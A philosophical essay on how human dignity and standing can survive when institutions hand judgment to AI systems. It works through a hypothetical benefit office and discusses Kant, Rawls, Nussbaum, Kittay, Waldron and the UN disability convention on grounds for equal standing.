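# Sustaining human dignity and standing when people no longer make the important decisions

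## What human standing is, and what happens when machines take over judgment

Human standing is the position of someone whose claims others must take into account and answer. A citizen who appeals against a tax bill has standing with the tax office, and a patient who refuses an operation has standing with the surgeon. People have standing partly because others regard them as capable of judgment, which means weighing a matter, deciding it and answering for the decision. Institutions now give parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI), often starting with sorting and summarising documents and then moving on to the recommendation itself. If this goes far enough, the result is externalised judgment, in which institutions rely on machines to judge and a decision no longer needs human judgment to take effect.

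In a hypothetical example, an office decides 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year. Suppose a panel of experienced assessors with unlimited time could establish what each claimant was due. By that standard, the office's officials decide 12% of claims wrongly, or 1,200 a year, either refusing someone who qualifies or paying someone who does not. A computer system working from the same files would decide 8% wrongly, or 800 a year. The system could therefore seem like an improvement even if every official were diligent and careful.

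### Dignity, respect and esteem

"Dignity" has two meanings that matter here. Intrinsic dignity is the equal worth that modern human-rights thinking attributes to every human being. People keep it even when others disrespect it, though philosophers still disagree about its basis. Social dignity is the respect a person receives through roles, membership and treatment by others, and it can rise or fall. The social meaning is older. For the Roman statesman Cicero, *dignitas* was the honour due to a man for his position and his service to the republic.

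Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), argue that AI mainly threatens social dignity. They imagine an appellate judge, Cynthia, walking to lunch when a stranger who doesn't know who she is spits near her feet. The stranger violates her social dignity as a member of the community but not her dignity as a judge, which depends on the robe, the courtroom and public recognition of her office. Judicial dignity exists only while conventions and institutions support it, so a change in how courts work can lower it even if every judge behaves well.

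Tamez and Symons also call intrinsic dignity "orthogonal" to the social impact of particular technologies. For someone designing an institution, this seems too strong. A benefit office cannot reduce a claimant's intrinsic worth, but it can act as though she had none, for instance by leaving her no one she can take an objection to. Tamez and Symons accept that people can violate intrinsic dignity. Because intrinsic dignity never changes, it is a poor measure of how AI affects someone's position, but it may still be the source of what the office owes her.

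Similarly, people are owed respect whether or not they have earned esteem. Recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. The office owes it even to the rudest claimant with the weakest case. Esteem is regard that someone earns by a contribution, skill or achievement. An official known for getting hard cases right may lose some esteem when a system gets more of them right, but she is still owed recognition respect.

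### Judgment and calculation

People worried about replacing judgment with calculation before any machine could plausibly do it. In her 1971 essay "Lying in Politics", the political philosopher Hannah Arendt discussed the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of American policy in Vietnam. She complained that the officials behind the war had calculated when they should have judged, putting percentages on risks and returns as if human affairs obeyed laws like those of physics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, took up the contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early conversational program, and had watched people attribute human qualities to it. He concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

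Calculation in this sense means getting from fixed inputs to an output by a set procedure. Judgment is working out how a general rule applies to a particular case when the rule itself does not settle the question. Suppose the benefit goes to anyone who cannot "reliably" walk 50 metres. A claimant manages the distance on four days out of seven and spends the following day in bed. Counting the days is calculation. Deciding whether she can walk the distance "reliably", given what the benefit is for, takes judgment. So does noticing that the doctor only ever watched her walk indoors.

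The distinction is real, but it does not mark the limit of what machines can do. A current language model will answer the question about "reliably" and give reasons, and its answer may match the expert panel's more often than the official's does. A defender of Weizenbaum can reply that the machine is still only calculating, since nothing is at stake for it. That may be right, but an official with forty files to clear by Friday is often doing something close to calculation too, and the claimant's money starts or stops whatever we call the process. Judgment becomes externalised when an institution uses a machine's output where it used to rely on human judgment, whether or not machines "really" judge.

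### How far machine judgment has come

Forecasting is a useful test, because questions about elections or wars call for judgment and events later show who was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on the same questions. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The change came quickly. A year earlier the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, took that back while the Cup was still running, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. (He works with a company that builds such systems, though the leaderboard is public.)

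Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares professional forecasters with automated ones, or "bots". Metaculus counted 173 bots and 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, covers the next round. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 94 times in 100. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

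Four professionals still finished above every bot on a leaderboard that ranks everyone individually. Professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bot also matters a lot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, which should worry an office that buys a system without comparing it with others.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to other decisions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how performance decays on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash changes if a particular party wins. Officials face conditional questions all the time, such as what will happen to this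 woman if the office refuses her, and often no later event reveals whether they answered well. Still, the forecasting results make it prudent to plan for a system that is better than the people it advises.

### How judgment passes out of human hands

*The Death of Judgment?* (2026), by Thomas A. Smith of the University of San Diego School of Law, starts from this situation, in which the machine's advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. Smith argues that judgment may decline even when the advice is good, through a series of steps that are each reasonable. Most writing about AI and decisions instead concerns machines that err. The legal theorist Lawrence Solum introduced the essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026).

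At first, the office gives officials the system's recommendation on each file and lets them decide. The recommendations are wrong in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for officials working without them.

An official who disagrees with the system's recommendation has to decide whom to trust. Every claim is either paid or refused, so when she and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that the officials and the system are both wrong on the same 400 claims a year. Only the officials are wrong on another 800 claims, and only the system is wrong on another 400. They disagree on these 1,200 claims, and the system is right in two-thirds of them. The system is right in most disagreements however many errors they share. With no shared errors, it would be right in 1,200 of 2,000 disagreements, or 60%. Unless the official has a special reason to trust her own judgment on a particular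 claim, she should follow the advice. This is rational deference, which means following a machine's advice because it is reliably better than one's own judgment, and Smith accepts that there are strong reasons for it.

Management then adds a rule that an official who departs from the system must write a memo explaining why, while one who agrees just clicks a button. The motive is sensible, since departures would be wrong two times in three. But the rule discourages disagreement whatever the merits of the claim. If the official departs and is wrong, her name is on the memo, whereas few people will blame her for following the system when it is wrong. She also stops writing out her reasons in the great majority of cases, where she agrees, and so loses a chance to notice that she actually disagrees.

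Smith argues that this, repeated over a career, "may erode the capacities on which meaningful human control depends". Meaningful human control requires that a system's actions respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands them and is responsible for them. On 400 claims the official was right and the system wrong. An official who could pick out those claims, and defer on the rest, would cut the office's errors from 800 to 400, far fewer than either makes alone. Picking them out takes skill that comes from working through files, and a recruit who has only seen files with a recommendation attached may never acquire it. Experiments would have to establish how fast such skill fades. The loss would not show up in the error rate, because an office that had lost the skill entirely would still report 8%. Smith expects the benefits of preserving judgment to become harder to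 measure as machines improve.

Nobody in this story decides that officials should stop judging. The paperwork rule would be the easiest step for the office to change, for example by asking for reasons on a sample of the files where the official and the system agree. Smith also treats preserving judgment as a problem of institutional design.

*The Human After the Reboot*, a 2026 post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, argues that this matters more than the decline of mental arithmetic. In its account, writing externalised memory, calculators externalised calculation and search engines externalised retrieval, but AI is beginning to externalise "preliminary judgment", the early work of settling what the problem is. On this view, a perfectly accurate machine makes the problem worse, because people then have even less reason to work anything out for themselves. The post is an essay without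 data, and it separates memory from judgment too neatly, since an official who remembers no earlier cases has little to compare a new one with. Its point about how problems are framed is stronger, and Smith makes a related one. A system that prepares the record can settle which questions the officer will see before the officer has judged anything. If the summary of a claimant's file leaves out the day in bed, the question about "reliably" never comes up, and a review that compares decisions with outcomes will not reveal the omission.

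In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without guidance from another. It is self-imposed when its cause is a lack of courage and resolve rather than a lack of understanding. His examples were relying on a book in place of one's understanding, a pastor in place of one's conscience, and a physician to choose one's diet. His remedy was the motto "Have courage to use your own understanding!"

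Smith denies that the charge fits the deferring official, even though she resembles the other examples. Her dependence comes from a series of sound decisions, so telling her to be brave will not end it. The figures support Smith's view, since errors would go back up from 800 a year to 1,200 if the officials trusted themselves in every disagreement. Kant thought the danger of thinking for oneself was small because people learn after a few mistakes, but in a benefit office those mistakes harm the claimants.

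Kant also asks less of officials than the motto suggests. He says that someone in a civic post must often obey, but remains free to criticise the arrangement in public as a scholar. An official who follows the system at her desk and attacks it in print would meet that standard. Kant also says that a person whom nobody has ever allowed to try becomes, for the time being, actually incapable. That point still applies here, and it could be true of the recruit, who has done nothing cowardly.

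### The claimant and the official

Handing judgment to machines affects the standing of two people, whose interests can conflict. One is the decision-subject, the person the office is deciding about. The other is the person who used to decide.

Tamez and Symons give the fullest account of what happens to the person who used to decide. They argue that judges owe much of their social dignity to their work as reason-givers, who interpret the law and explain the outcome. If a system takes over the interpreting, the judge becomes an overseer of its outputs. She then looks passive if she relies on the system and defensive or irrational if she rejects it. The official with her memo is in a similar position.

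When a machine makes a decision, the person affected may lose the chance to understand the reasons for it and to challenge them. Tamez and Symons concede that courts already tolerate some secrecy, since juries deliberate in private and judges do not explain every ruling. But in court, they argue, people can still identify an individual who is responsible. This suggests the importance of answerability, which is an identifiable person's duty to give reasons for a decision and to accept challenge and correction.

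Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer outcomes would justify a lower status for judges. Part of their reply is that present tools are not good enough to justify it, because they rely on noisy data and tie sentencing to a single philosophy of punishment. That argument no longer applies once a system is reliably better, as the one in the benefit office already is. An official's loss of esteem is a real loss, but it is a weak reason for the office to make 400 more wrong decisions every year. The rest of their reply, that a human presence protects people's ability to question and object, does not depend on the machine performing badly.

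Smith builds on that second kind of reason. A person deciding her own affairs may weigh the value of taking part for herself, and she can let a machine manage her pension if she likes. When an official decides for others, human judgment should be kept because the people affected have a claim to a decision by an answerable office. Because the claim belongs to them, officials cannot waive it, even if they would gladly hand over the work. Smith also holds that a judge must adopt the machine's analysis and not merely sign it. If an official approves forty recommendations in a morning, a claimant who is refused can write to a named person, but nobody can explain the refusal.

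If the claim to an answerable decision belongs to the claimant, though, she may want to trade it for a correct decision. She has an obvious reason to do so if officials would wrongly refuse her but the system would rightly pay her. Whether the office may offer her that trade, or owes her an answerable decision whatever she prefers, depends on what her standing is based on.

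## Grounds for standing that do not depend on what a person does

Suppose the benefit office automates every decision and no other employer needs its former officials' judgment. If standing came only from making decisions, those officials would have none left, and most claimants would never have had much. Philosophers and theologians have long argued that a person has dignity whether or not anyone consults her. Their accounts differ on who has dignity, and some give institutions far more guidance than others.

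### The capacity for morality

Kant gave the best-known account in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. Kant ascribed dignity to morality and to "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality". He was referring to the capacity for self-legislation. A person can ask whether everyone could act on the principle she is acting on, and can abide by the answer even when doing so is against her interests.

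Kant listed skill and diligence in work among the things that have a market price, and keeping promises among those with inner worth. When a benefit office brings in a machine that assesses claims better than an official does, it replaces her skill, which on his account always had a price. She can still refuse to lie to a claimant, and someone who has not held a job for twenty years can be honest too.

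Scholars dispute how Kant derived the duty of respect from the capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* reports Oliver Sensen's view that Kant did not base the duty on human beings' inner value. On that reading, the moral law commands respect for people directly, so nobody has to find something precious in a person before owing them respect.

On the more common reading, it is unclear whether someone who never uses the capacity still deserves respect for having it. Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, points out that "capacity" can mean either a developed ability or a potential that may never be developed. A developed moral ability might well deserve respect, but some people lack it. Everyone may have the potential, but potential usually calls for a narrower response. A professor who sees that a student could become a brilliant physicist may feel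 obliged to help her become one, but that duty makes no sense if the student never will. Dean suspects that people find the idea of respecting a capacity persuasive because they picture the developed ability while claiming only the potential.

Whether dignity rests on developed ability or on potential matters if the capacity decays. Imagine an official who for twenty years has asked a machine not only about files but also about moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much of her time she owes her father. Kant's warning about people who never get to try thinking for themselves could then apply to her conscience. If dignity rests on developed ability, she has lost some, and the people who rely most on machines have the weakest claims on everyone else. If it rests on potential, she keeps all of it, but then her most obvious claim is to help recovering the ability. That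 does not explain why the office may not lie to her or stop her pension without a reason. Dean makes a similar point about promises. Breaking them may discourage other people from keeping theirs, but that is hardly what makes it wrong.

Dean still accepts a duty to respect everyone, or nearly everyone, but thinks it needs a different basis, such as the rules that idealised bargainers would agree on. A Kantian could also reply that the capacity determines only whom we owe duties to, and that the rest of the theory determines what those duties are. Potential would then have a smaller role, roughly the one Rawls gives it.

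### A threshold, and a reason not to look above it

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) argues that equal justice is owed to moral persons, who can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. A minimal capacity is enough, and Rawls includes infants because the requirement refers to "a capacity and not to the realization of it". He attributes failure to develop the capacity to bad luck or unjust social circumstances. That explanation would also fit a person whose judgment weakened because no institution let her use it.

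People have this capacity to different degrees, but Rawls argues that it can still be a basis for equality. He treats it as a range property, which everything within a certain range has equally. In his example, a point near the centre of a circle is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge.

Suppose that people's reasoning could be scored on a single scale, with the minimum for moral personality at 20. A claimant scores 35 and an official scores 70. If the office weighted their objections by score, the claimant would have a third of the total weight (35 out of 105). Adding a machine that scores 140 would cut the claimant's share to a seventh (35 out of 245), although she reasons as well as before, and the official's from two-thirds to two-sevenths. Each higher-scoring version of the machine would reduce both shares further. With a threshold, everyone above 20 has the same basic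 rights, whatever the machine scores. People would also keep those rights if their reasoning declined but stayed above the threshold, as it would if years of clicking "agree" took the official from 70 to 40.

A machine would not qualify as a moral person in Rawls's sense merely by reasoning well, because it would also need a good of its own and a desire to act justly. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, exclude machines altogether because they hold that minds like ours exist only in living bodies. If a machine did qualify, people would share their status with it without losing their own, though giving it a vote would reduce the weight of theirs.

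None of this protects the official's job. Rawls treats unusual skill in applying principles as a natural asset like any other. People with outstanding judicial virtues may hold the offices that need them and receive the benefits attached, but they get no extra basic liberty. By the same reasoning, the office could hand its assessments to whoever or whatever makes them best, as long as everyone's rights stayed equal.

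Rawls also thinks people expect natural differences to undermine equality because they assume that the purpose of morality is to maximise something. If the goal is the greatest total satisfaction, differences in people's capacity for satisfaction, or in their productive skill, can justify unequal rights. An office that aimed only to make the fewest wrong decisions would be a maximiser of this kind, and so would have a reason to ignore complaints from people whose complaints are usually mistaken.

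The threshold can still seem arbitrary, because the small gap in reasoning ability between scores of 19 and 21 changes a person's standing while the much larger gap between 21 and 90 does not. The philosopher Ian Carter answers that respecting people sometimes means treating them as agents without measuring the abilities that make them agents, which he calls opacity respect. A polling clerk may know that one voter is a professor of constitutional law and that the next has never read a manifesto, but he gives each of them one ballot. Carter argues in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) that such a policy does not require anyone to deny these differences, because political status is a social construction and people have moral reasons to base it on the range property rather than on individual scores.

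Opacity respect is hard to apply in a disability-benefit office, which has to assess what people can do. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter, 2019) distinguishes a version that binds only the state from one that also binds individuals. In the broader version, individuals do not assess one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state also does not assess certain further capacities. Measuring how far a claimant can walk seems acceptable under either version. Asking how well she plans a journey or handles money comes closer to assessing her capacities as an agent, and the office may have to ask because the benefit depends on the answer. It can still disregard the answer when deciding whether to hear her complaint. A system that ranked complaints by the complainant's intelligence would violate opacity respect even if its predictions were very accurate.

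Opacity only helps people who are already above the threshold, however, and someone has to assess people's capacities to know who is. Rawls admits that people permanently without moral personality "may present a difficulty". He declines to say whether the capacity is necessary for equal justice, and adds that refusing justice to those without it would in any case be unwise, because of the risk to just institutions. That reasoning protects a severely disabled woman as a precaution, which is weaker than saying that she is owed justice. Hanna and Kazim accept the conclusion that Rawls avoids, since on their broadly Kantian theory, human beings who permanently lack the neurobiological basis for the relevant capacities do not have human dignity.

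### A dignity that comes from God

The Christian account does not need such a line. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a papal letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI, begins with a humanity "created by God in all its grandeur". Its chapter on the foundations of Catholic social teaching presents the human person as the image of God and affirms the equal dignity of all human beings. A newborn therefore has the same dignity as a judge. Being made by God is a fact about a person's origin, and neither dementia nor the arrival of a better forecaster can change it.

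Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and he takes their tower as an image of any effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency". Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, gave each family a section to build and listened to their concerns. On this account, people's dignity does not come from their work, but a society that takes it seriously gives them a part in the work, which requires more than leaving their rights intact while others do it.

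The account covers everyone, but it depends on a premise that many people reject and that a public office in a secular state could not give a claimant as its reason. Leo XIV says he wants a dialogue with all men and women of our time, and much of what he says about Babel would hold without the theology, but the claim that dignity is equal and permanent is harder to separate from it. The doctrine of the divine image is also less clearly the origin of the modern idea of human dignity than people tend to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bonnie Kent's finding that medieval scholars wrote a great deal about both dignity and the divine image but did not connect them in a way that yields the modern idea. A believer can accept this finding because it concerns the history of the idea.

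### Need, capability and care

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects to separating human dignity from the rest of human nature, as Kantians do. People are animals who begin life helpless, fall ill and often end life helpless again. For Nussbaum, reasoning is one of the things such an animal does, and needing care does not diminish its dignity. She argues that people are entitled to ten capabilities, meaning things they are actually able to do and be. These include bodily health, affiliation with others, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a threshold level of each.

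This is more useful to a designer than a bare statement of equal worth, since an office can check whether a claimant is able to do something. It also gives a clearer answer about unused capacities. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum distinguished the internal development a person needs in order to act from the combined capability she has when outside conditions also let her act. Someone who could vote but stays at home still has the combined capability. Someone who is able to judge, but whose judgment every institution now ignores, has only the internal part. Externalised judgment could therefore deprive people of something Nussbaum thinks they are owed as a matter of justice, even if their skill and dignity remain intact.

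Nussbaum's approach is hardest to apply to people with severe cognitive disabilities. She keeps a single list of capabilities for everyone, partly because a shorter list for some people would make it easy to stop trying to help them. When a person cannot exercise a capability herself, a guardian may do so for her, and Nussbaum has argued that this should extend to voting. But a single list seems to imply that someone who will never reach the threshold for practical reason cannot have a fully dignified life, however well other people look after her.

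The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with severe cognitive disabilities. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay bases equality on the fact that everyone is "some mother's child" rather than on abilities. Nobody survives infancy unless another person does the work of keeping her alive, and that person treats the child as someone who matters before the child can do anything to deserve it. To succeed, the carer needs other people to treat the child as worth caring for too. Someone who treats Sesha as worthless therefore wrongs her and also dismisses the work of everyone who has cared for her.

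In a later article, "At the Margins of Moral Personhood" (2005), Kittay argued that philosophers who base moral standing on cognitive ability often know very little about the people they exclude. She held that being human is more like belonging to a family than passing a test. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, two of the philosophers she was answering, reply that species membership has no moral importance in itself, and that some animals have greater cognitive abilities than some humans. It is also unclear what happens to a child's claim when her carer is cruel, if part of that claim comes from the carer's devotion. Kittay can say that somebody must have cared for the child or she would not be alive, but the child's claim against cruelty should not depend on her having been cared for.

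The example is persuasive even for people who reject Kittay's explanation of it. An infant has never made a consequential decision, yet an office would wrong her if it dismissed her claim because she was an infant. Anyone who accepts this accepts that standing does not require making decisions. It would be strange to protect the infant's claims but give less weight to an official's because a machine now does her job.

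### Legal capacity without a test of ability

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) turns a version of this idea into law. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" and requires states to give them the support they may need to exercise it. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for instance by signing a lease. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. The committee says that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because of a real or supposed lack of mental capacity.

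Suppose the benefit office owes a man with a learning disability a year's back payments, and he wants to spend the money on a long train trip. In a substituted decision, a court-appointed guardian decides what is in his best interests and might put the money in a savings account. In a supported decision, someone he trusts uses pictures to explain what else the money could buy, gives him time, and then helps him book the tickets. He may decide badly, as anyone might, but the decision is legally his. The committee wants states to replace substituted decisions with supported ones, and says that people may also refuse support.

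One of the committee's objections to tests of mental capacity is that they rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the human mind can be assessed accurately, and that anyone who fails is then denied a basic right. Carter gives a similar reason for not looking into people's capacities, but his opacity applies only to people who meet a minimum threshold, while the committee wants the law to recognise every adult, whatever their mental capacity.

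This is very hard to apply in some cases, such as when a patient is unconscious and nobody can help her decide anything. The committee says others should then act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on their view of her best interests. This changes the standard, because a reckless mountaineer and a cautious accountant might get different treatment for the same injury. But another person still makes the decision, and critics doubt that this counts as support. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow substituted decisions in some circumstances.

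The most valuable part of the model for a world with very capable machines is that it separates reasoning well from having authority. The man's sister may be far better with money than he is, but Article 12 does not give her the decision for that reason. It is hard to see, then, why a machine's greater ability should give it an ordinary adult's decisions. The machine could predict that a claimant has a 10% chance of winning an appeal, explain why, and help her write it. Withdrawing the appeal for her would be a substituted decision, however good the prediction.

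The model applies less well to the official. When she rules on a claim, she uses a power that the office gave her for the claimant's sake and may take back. Her own will and preferences were never supposed to decide the outcome. Legal capacity lets the claimant apply, hire a lawyer and appeal, but it doesn't give her a say in what the office decides. She could still do all three if the office were fully automated.

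Support from a machine also carries a risk that the committee's safeguards do not really address. The safeguards are meant to catch undue influence, whose signs include fear, threats, deception and manipulation. A system that is honest and nearly always right can influence a person's decisions without any of these. A claimant would be free to follow its advice about her home, her treatment and her money for thirty years, and she could keep her full legal capacity while making very few decisions of her own. Article 12 leaves it to her supporters to decide whether they should sometimes ask what she thinks before telling her what the machine recommends.

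### Whether the idea does any work

Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that people have any claims simply because they are human. In *After Virtue* (1981) he compared belief in such rights to belief in witches and unicorns, because every attempt to give good reasons for them had failed. He was writing about rights, but the same objection can be made to the idea that everyone has equal worth regardless of merit or membership. The disagreements above give him some support, since Kantians, Catholics and Kittay agree that the infant counts but give incompatible reasons.

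MacIntyre still thought that the infant counts. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he argued that people become independent reasoners only because others looked after them and taught them, and that almost everyone will be dependent again. Anyone who has received such care owes it to whoever needs it, including people who can never return it. This explains many of the duties that matter here without appealing to an invisible property. But MacIntyre thought it required communities much smaller than a modern state, and he offers little guidance to a national office with 10,000 claimants. A person can also believe, without proof, that torturing a stranger is wrong for reasons unrelated to her community. Disagreement about why people matter is weaker evidence that they don't matter than MacIntyre suggests.

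Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) make a more practical complaint in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. Writers have appealed to dignity to argue both for and against robots that care for old people, and have done the same with sex robots. Sometimes the word is only a slogan that stops the conversation. At other times it stands in for a more specific concern, such as discrimination, loss of autonomy or the absence of any human being, and Rueda and colleagues would rather people named that concern. They add that some philosophers now think a machine with the right properties could have dignity too, so the word may not distinguish people from machines for long.

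In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) reply that researchers can remedy careless use of the concept by specifying which kind of dignity they mean and by asking people in surveys whether they felt that others respected their worth. They also deny that autonomy or equality can replace dignity. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not identical to any of them. A designer who pursued autonomy alone could neglect fairness without noticing.

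The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Rueda and colleagues object mainly to vague uses of dignity. Lamberton and colleagues accept that objection and concede that dignity may sometimes rank below other goals, such as scientific discovery. Rueda and colleagues have the better advice for an office writing its rules, because an official can act on "tell her who decided, and let her reply" but not on "respect the claimant's dignity". Lamberton and colleagues are right that no single rule of this kind covers everything. Their surveys need careful interpretation, though, because they measure how people feel about their treatment. A courteous chatbot could score very well with claimants even if nobody at the office read their objections. Lamberton and colleagues also warn that users can experience something different from the respect designers try to convey.

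Rueda and colleagues also see a conceptual problem, because if intrinsic dignity never changes, it is unclear what anyone is supposed to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dignity* raises the same problem for a Catholic account on which dignity needs preserving and can be restored, since that suggests a person can lose it. According to the encyclopedia's main entry, the political theorist Laura Valentini concludes that inherent dignity is too opaque to explain human rights and distracts from their purpose of restraining the powerful.

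Separating dignity from its recognition resolves part of the puzzle. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, points out that a man can be legally free while his captors keep him in chains, and that chaining him is wrong because he is legally free. Rueda and colleagues allow for a reply of this kind. Intrinsic dignity can therefore explain why a person's claim does not lapse when she loses her job, her skill or her mind. This explanation is valuable in an institution under pressure to give most attention to the people most useful to it.

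Intrinsic worth still does not settle which treatment ignores someone's dignity. The office could refuse a claim by machine, by a tired official or by drawing lots, and the claimant's intrinsic worth would be the same in every case. Some philosophers therefore start from the wrongs done to people. Adam Etinson proposes studying what violates dignity to understand what it is. Andrea Sangiovanni, whose book Galeotti (2018) discusses, abandons the concept of dignity and asks instead what is wrong with treating people as inferiors. His examples include humiliating people and treating adults as if they were children. Both wrongs lie in how one person treats another, not in any change to the victim's capacities.

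## Grounds for standing that depend on how people treat one another

People can treat someone as an inferior whatever her capacities are, so some philosophers conclude that standing consists in how others treat a person. Just as a banknote is worth ten pounds because people accept it as ten pounds, a claimant may have standing with the benefit office because officials and courts, under the rules, treat her as someone the office must answer. These accounts give a designer more guidance on what to build than accounts of inner worth do, but they also make standing depend on how other people continue to treat her. A society whose members no longer make important decisions is a hard test for these accounts, because people there may have less reason to defer to one another.

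### A high rank for everyone

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, argues that "dignity" originally named a rank and still does. A statute of 1399 recorded that Richard II had given up the crown and all the "Dignite" that went with it. Dukes and bishops also had dignities, and an English court once held that a doctorate was one. Waldron hypothesizes that modern societies kept the rank and promoted everyone to it. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's image of a caste society with only one, very high caste. In such a society, an assault on a shop assistant is something like an assault on a prince. Similarly, the Geneva Conventions extend to common soldiers the protection from humiliation that chivalry might have given a captured knight.

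Waldron contrasts rank with Kant's worth beyond price. People protect or promote what is valuable, he says, whereas they respect and defer to someone of high rank. A rank also consists of particular rights and duties, so an office can list them. And it may not need any moral fact behind it. Waldron cites Arendt on ancient Athens, whose citizens treated one another as political equals without believing that nature had made them so. They produced the equality with devices such as an equal right to speak in the assembly, equal votes and equal liability for jury service. (All three devices gave people something to judge.)

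Infants fit this picture reasonably well. Waldron follows John Locke in comparing them to heirs, who were born to a title they do not yet hold. The comparison works less well for a woman with a severe cognitive disability who will never come into the inheritance, and Waldron concedes that her case needs attention.

Waldron also finds this rank in the way legal systems ordinarily work. Lawmakers mostly leave people to apply the law to themselves. For example, they can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed in fog, rather than to slow down by 15 miles an hour whenever visibility drops below a hundred metres. Drivers then have to work out what is reasonable, and in cases like this, he writes, ordinary people "can sometimes have the dignity of judges". If a dispute follows, a tribunal hears both sides and has to respond to their arguments in its reasons, because people, unlike a rabid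 animal or a dilapidated house, have a view about how the rule applies to them.

When a car sets its own speed in fog, the driver no longer needs to use her judgment, and she loses her small share in the dignity of judges. So does a claimant when a benefit system adjusts her payments from bank records before she has worked out whether she needs to report anything. People would keep much of the rank, since nobody has to make decisions to be safe from assault, secure at home or entitled to a hearing. But Waldron's comparison with judges suggests caution. He notes that courts protect a judge's dignity by punishing contempt, but that a judge's status also includes a role, powers and responsibilities. A state could similarly keep punishing insults to its citizens long after it had stopped giving them anything to do.

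### Whether rank can outlast power

Constitutional monarchies offer some evidence that people can keep their standing without making the important decisions. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot distinguished the "dignified" parts of the constitution, which win people's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, which govern. The monarch was the chief dignified part and the cabinet the chief efficient one. Bagehot thought the monarch still had the right to be consulted by ministers, to encourage them and to warn them. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, yet the crown still has its prestige.

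A person can hold a rank of this kind with very little power, as a Belgian case shows. In April 1990 King Baudouin refused, on grounds of conscience, to sign a law permitting abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him within two days. He kept the throne, although his refusal had not stopped the law.

A monarch's lasting rank is weak evidence that everyone else could keep theirs after losing power. A country can easily defer to one person, and a king has palaces, a staff and regular news coverage. Bagehot also thought the dignified parts of the constitution were useful, because they attracted the loyalty that ministers needed to govern. Democratic governments act in the name of the people, so citizens who no longer decided anything might come to hold a position like the monarch's, while machines did the governing. Their rank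 would be safest while whoever controlled the machines still needed their loyalty. Without that need, it could become a mere courtesy. The House of Lords Act 1999, for example, removed most hereditary peers from Parliament but left them their titles, and ministers have no particular reason to listen to those who lost their seats.

Waldron traces the vote to a nobleman's right to have his voice counted in great affairs of state. The right came to look mundane once tens of millions of people had it. He quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who knew that his own vote settled nothing but said he would miss having some part in public affairs if wise guardians ruled him. Hand's remark is some evidence that people would rather have a rank that gives them a small part in government than be governed well without any part in it.

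The Whanganui River in New Zealand has standing even though it makes no decisions. It became a legal person in 2017, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. The law recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who believe that the river has done its duty simply by existing and that they owe it care in return. A society could honour its members in the same way when it no longer needed them for anything. But the river cannot complain, so human guardians have to speak for it, and most adults would want more than to have guardians speak for them.

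### Claims and the people who can answer them

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall describes two things a woman could say to a man who is standing on her foot. She can point out that she is in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone nearby a reason to help. Or she can demand that he get off because it is her foot. In making the demand, she assumes that she has the authority to make it and that he can recognise that authority and act on it. For Darwall, a person's dignity includes this authority to make claims on others, and everyone has it equally.

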